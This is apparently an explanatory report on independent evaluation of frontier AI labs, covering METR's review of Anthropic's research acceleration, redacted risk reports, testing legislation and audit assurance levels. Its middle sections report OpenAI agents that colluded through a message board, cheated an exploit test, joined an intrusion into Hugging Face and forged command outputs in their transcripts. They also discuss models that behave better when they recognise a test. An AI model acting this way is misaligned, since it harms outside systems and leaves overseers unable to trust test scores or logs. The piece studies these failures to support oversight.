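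On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, outside evaluators will be able to check figures such as how much of the company's research is done by AI.

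Companies have some reason for caution about who gets this access. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Evaluators worry about their independence, because a company that can withdraw access next year has some influence over them even if it never pays them.

### Is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

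In its most prominent study of the year, METR examined how much AI was accelerating research and development at Anthropic, without running a model. If models help build their successors, a company may improve its models faster than outsiders can assess them.

METR had already reviewed a February report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. The argument relied on a small staff survey, in which the report counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was reassured by other evidence, including its own tests, which indicated that the model could not do research unaided in key fields. A document reviewer without those tests would probably have rejected a correct conclusion.

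Anthropic published its next risk report in August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in the report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its production software, and that AI made research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR saw between 12 August and 29 October. Anthropic shared measurements from its training runs and benchmark results for unreleased models, and its researchers explained to METR what the figures meant. METR also learned when each model had become available to most Anthropic employees, which can be long before the public hears of it. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it could not run them to check the scores.

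The main public calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks:

acceleration = points gained per month since October 2025 ÷ points gained per month from March 2024 to October 2025

The result was about 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from other companies lowered the figure to 1.4 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

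Overall, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. At twice the pace, a year's worth of the earlier progress takes six months. It takes about nine months at 1.3 times the pace and four at three times. The Dutch vehicle authority took 18 months to assess Tesla's software, so an authority working at that speed could finish its report several model generations too late.

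METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It subjectively estimated that help from AI accounted for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. This is compatible with the company as a whole speeding up by a factor of two, since an experiment that takes an hour to write may still have to wait a week for computers.

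The unreleased models were important to the result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that ability had jumped once and then improved at the old rate. The scores of newer internal models make a lasting change in that rate more plausible. Outsiders depend on the company for these scores, though they can test released models themselves.

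### What the August report left out

The public risk report included findings unfavorable to Anthropic. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company used the 186-page report to raise its rating of one risk from "very low" to "low" and disclose an eleven-month gap in a safety classifier that nobody had noticed earlier. It also acknowledged that models had become too capable for its best tests of research ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the report moderately encouraging, on the assumption that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

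METR could check that assumption for one section because it had the private version. The public version said the speed-up was less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that it was plausible the company had exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

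Both descriptions are defensible, and the numbers are very close. But Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, so a small difference in wording could decide whether readers thought the company was approaching the threshold or might already have reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

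Readers of METR's work still have to take much of it on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR was allowed to list the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

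Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR's conclusion still deserves more weight than Anthropic's own, because METR controlled its methods and published a finding awkward for the company. But METR found the miscounted survey answer in Anthropic's February report because it could examine the evidence, and outsiders cannot check the redacted parts of METR's assessment for a similar mistake.

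### Reading the records of a break-in

In August 2026, METR reported on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face the month before. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, the text a model writes while working towards an answer.

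OpenAI had given the agents a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to break into programs and retrieve hidden codes. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), one agent decided it could not solve its task legitimately and, on 8 July, set up a message board that other agents could reach. More than 50 agents posted there within hours, and they soon found a way to cheat on any task in the test. About 1,200 agents used the board in the week the investigators studied, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

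The transcripts also contain evidence of motive, which a record of network traffic would not. The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would fail them if it could detect that they had cheated. They rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

The records were not entirely reliable, though. More than 96 transcripts contained false command outputs that agents had produced deliberately. The examples that the investigators saw were obvious trial runs, and they found no case in which an agent had altered the original source of the transcripts, although other agents had tried. Those agents acted without anyone's instructions, whereas inspectors usually worry that a company will edit its logs. METR has since argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems.

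The investigators also needed extensive AI help to read such records. METR valued the tokens, which OpenAI supplied free, at about $400,000. The investigators relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself accounted for about 5% of the activity. In one case, they had to correct its summary because it did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively.

An unreleased model was responsible for most of the rest. The investigators could not question it because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and had restricted its own researchers' access as well. The journalists in Rotterdam could change one attribute and run the welfare model again, but METR could not repeat the ExploitGym tasks with, say, clearer instructions to see whether the agents would still have cheated. METR could therefore establish what the agents did and what reasons they wrote down, but not what in their training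 made them likely to do it.

The agreement excluded several other matters. OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its own infrastructure after 13 July. The investigators did not examine either activity and could not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. A company that sets the scope of an investigation can cooperate fully and still withhold the most embarrassing information. Shortly before this investigation, METR had called on companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, according to The Decoder.

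### Models that recognise a test

The ExploitGym agents knew they were being scored, and this changed their behaviour. Models can also recognise tests that their developers intended to look like ordinary work. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave several models a mix of transcripts from tests and real use and asked which were which. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.83, well above chance but below the human figure of 0.92. Anthropic reported the same year that, in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated safety audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test. Today's models are much more capable than these.

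Recognition doesn't matter if the model behaves the same way regardless. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, then the measured failure rate is too low. In the simplest case, a model never fails a test it recognises, and

measured failure rate = (1 − a) × f

where a is the share of tests that it recognises and f is its failure rate in the others. If a is 80% and f is 0.5%, evaluators will measure 0.1%. Clean results also become less reassuring. After 3,000 runs without a failure, evaluators could normally be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in 1,000. If the model recognised 80% of the runs, only 600 would say anything about its behaviour elsewhere, and the limit would rise to one in 200. In practice nobody knows a exactly, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

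A test can also overstate how dangerous a model is, because a model that thinks a scenario is fictional may do things it would refuse to do if it thought people could be hurt.

A model's ability to recognize tests affects some conclusions more than others. A model that writes a working attack program has shown that it can, whether or not it recognized the test. Claims that a model will behave well when nobody is watching are affected most. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users' or developers' work, and raised the concern that the model's recognition of tests might weaken the evidence about its intentions.

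Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on the published safety benchmarks. She thinks there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Evaluators can compare test results with transcripts from real use, but only if the company consents to share its records.

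### Should Congress require testing?

Companies that sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Anthropic says it has, pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company can keep that pledge and still choose its evaluator and the terms of access. Several American proposals would take away at least some of that choice.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers could not release such a model without taking part, and they would have to supply code, training data and parameters on request. Violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department already guards nuclear secrets, so it has more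 experience than most agencies in protecting dangerous information.

Supporters of compulsory testing can point to the terms that METR has had to accept. An agency with a legal right of access could have asked OpenAI about May as well as July, and could have read Anthropic's redacted evidence under a duty of secrecy. It could also test models from companies that refuse to cooperate voluntarily. Opponents see such a bill as a licensing system that would delay useful products and help Chinese competitors. An agency that held many companies' parameters would also be an attractive target for spies, although testers could instead work on the developers' own machines.

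Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web, safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording, which it called "not precise enough".

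One argument for leaving evaluators unlicensed is that the field is small and its methods are changing quickly, so a licensing agency might admit only a few large firms and exclude the researchers who understand the models best. Without licensing, however, companies may hire whoever is easiest to satisfy. Licensing would reduce that risk but would not be enough on its own. TÜV Rheinland had an official designation and still missed the industrial silicone in PIP's implants.

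The requirement that a court find an imminent catastrophe before a model can be blocked seems a more serious weakness. Court approval protects companies from arbitrary or political decisions. But evidence about frontier models tends to look like METR's, with a best estimate of two and a plausible range from 1.3 to 3, and a judge could accept such evidence without finding an imminent catastrophe. California's motor vehicle department acted against Waymo within six days, after three cars had entered a construction closure, and did not have to prove how many people might otherwise have died.

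Cotra's objection applies to any of these bills. She thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. This is a good argument against writing pass marks into law now, but a weaker one against compulsory access, since evaluators need evidence from inside the companies to develop better methods. Mowshowitz endorses a quicker step proposed by the journalist Kelsey Piper, which is for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read METR's full report. That would require no new test or law, but it would produce evidence about only one company at one time.

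### Grades of assurance

All the arrangements above have at some point been called "independent evaluation", although they range from reading one document to spending eleven weeks on interviews and internal data. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, wants auditors to state how much confidence their work can support. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of the company's information on trust. At the highest, they verify continuously and can detect deliberate deception by the company. The paper recommends the first level as a starting point for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones, while the upper two need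 further research.

Such a scale would help readers compare audits, and a law could require a higher level as models become more dangerous. It might also have made the limits of METR's November assessment clearer to people who saw only a headline such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR had remarkable access but relied on benchmark scores Anthropic produced for models METR never ran.

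A single grade could also mislead, because an audit's evidence might deserve a high level on a model's abilities and a low one on whether the model behaves well unobserved. Auditors would do better to grade each conclusion separately. After the ExploitGym incident, the highest level would also have to cover deception by the model itself, including cases where the company knows no more about it than the auditor does.
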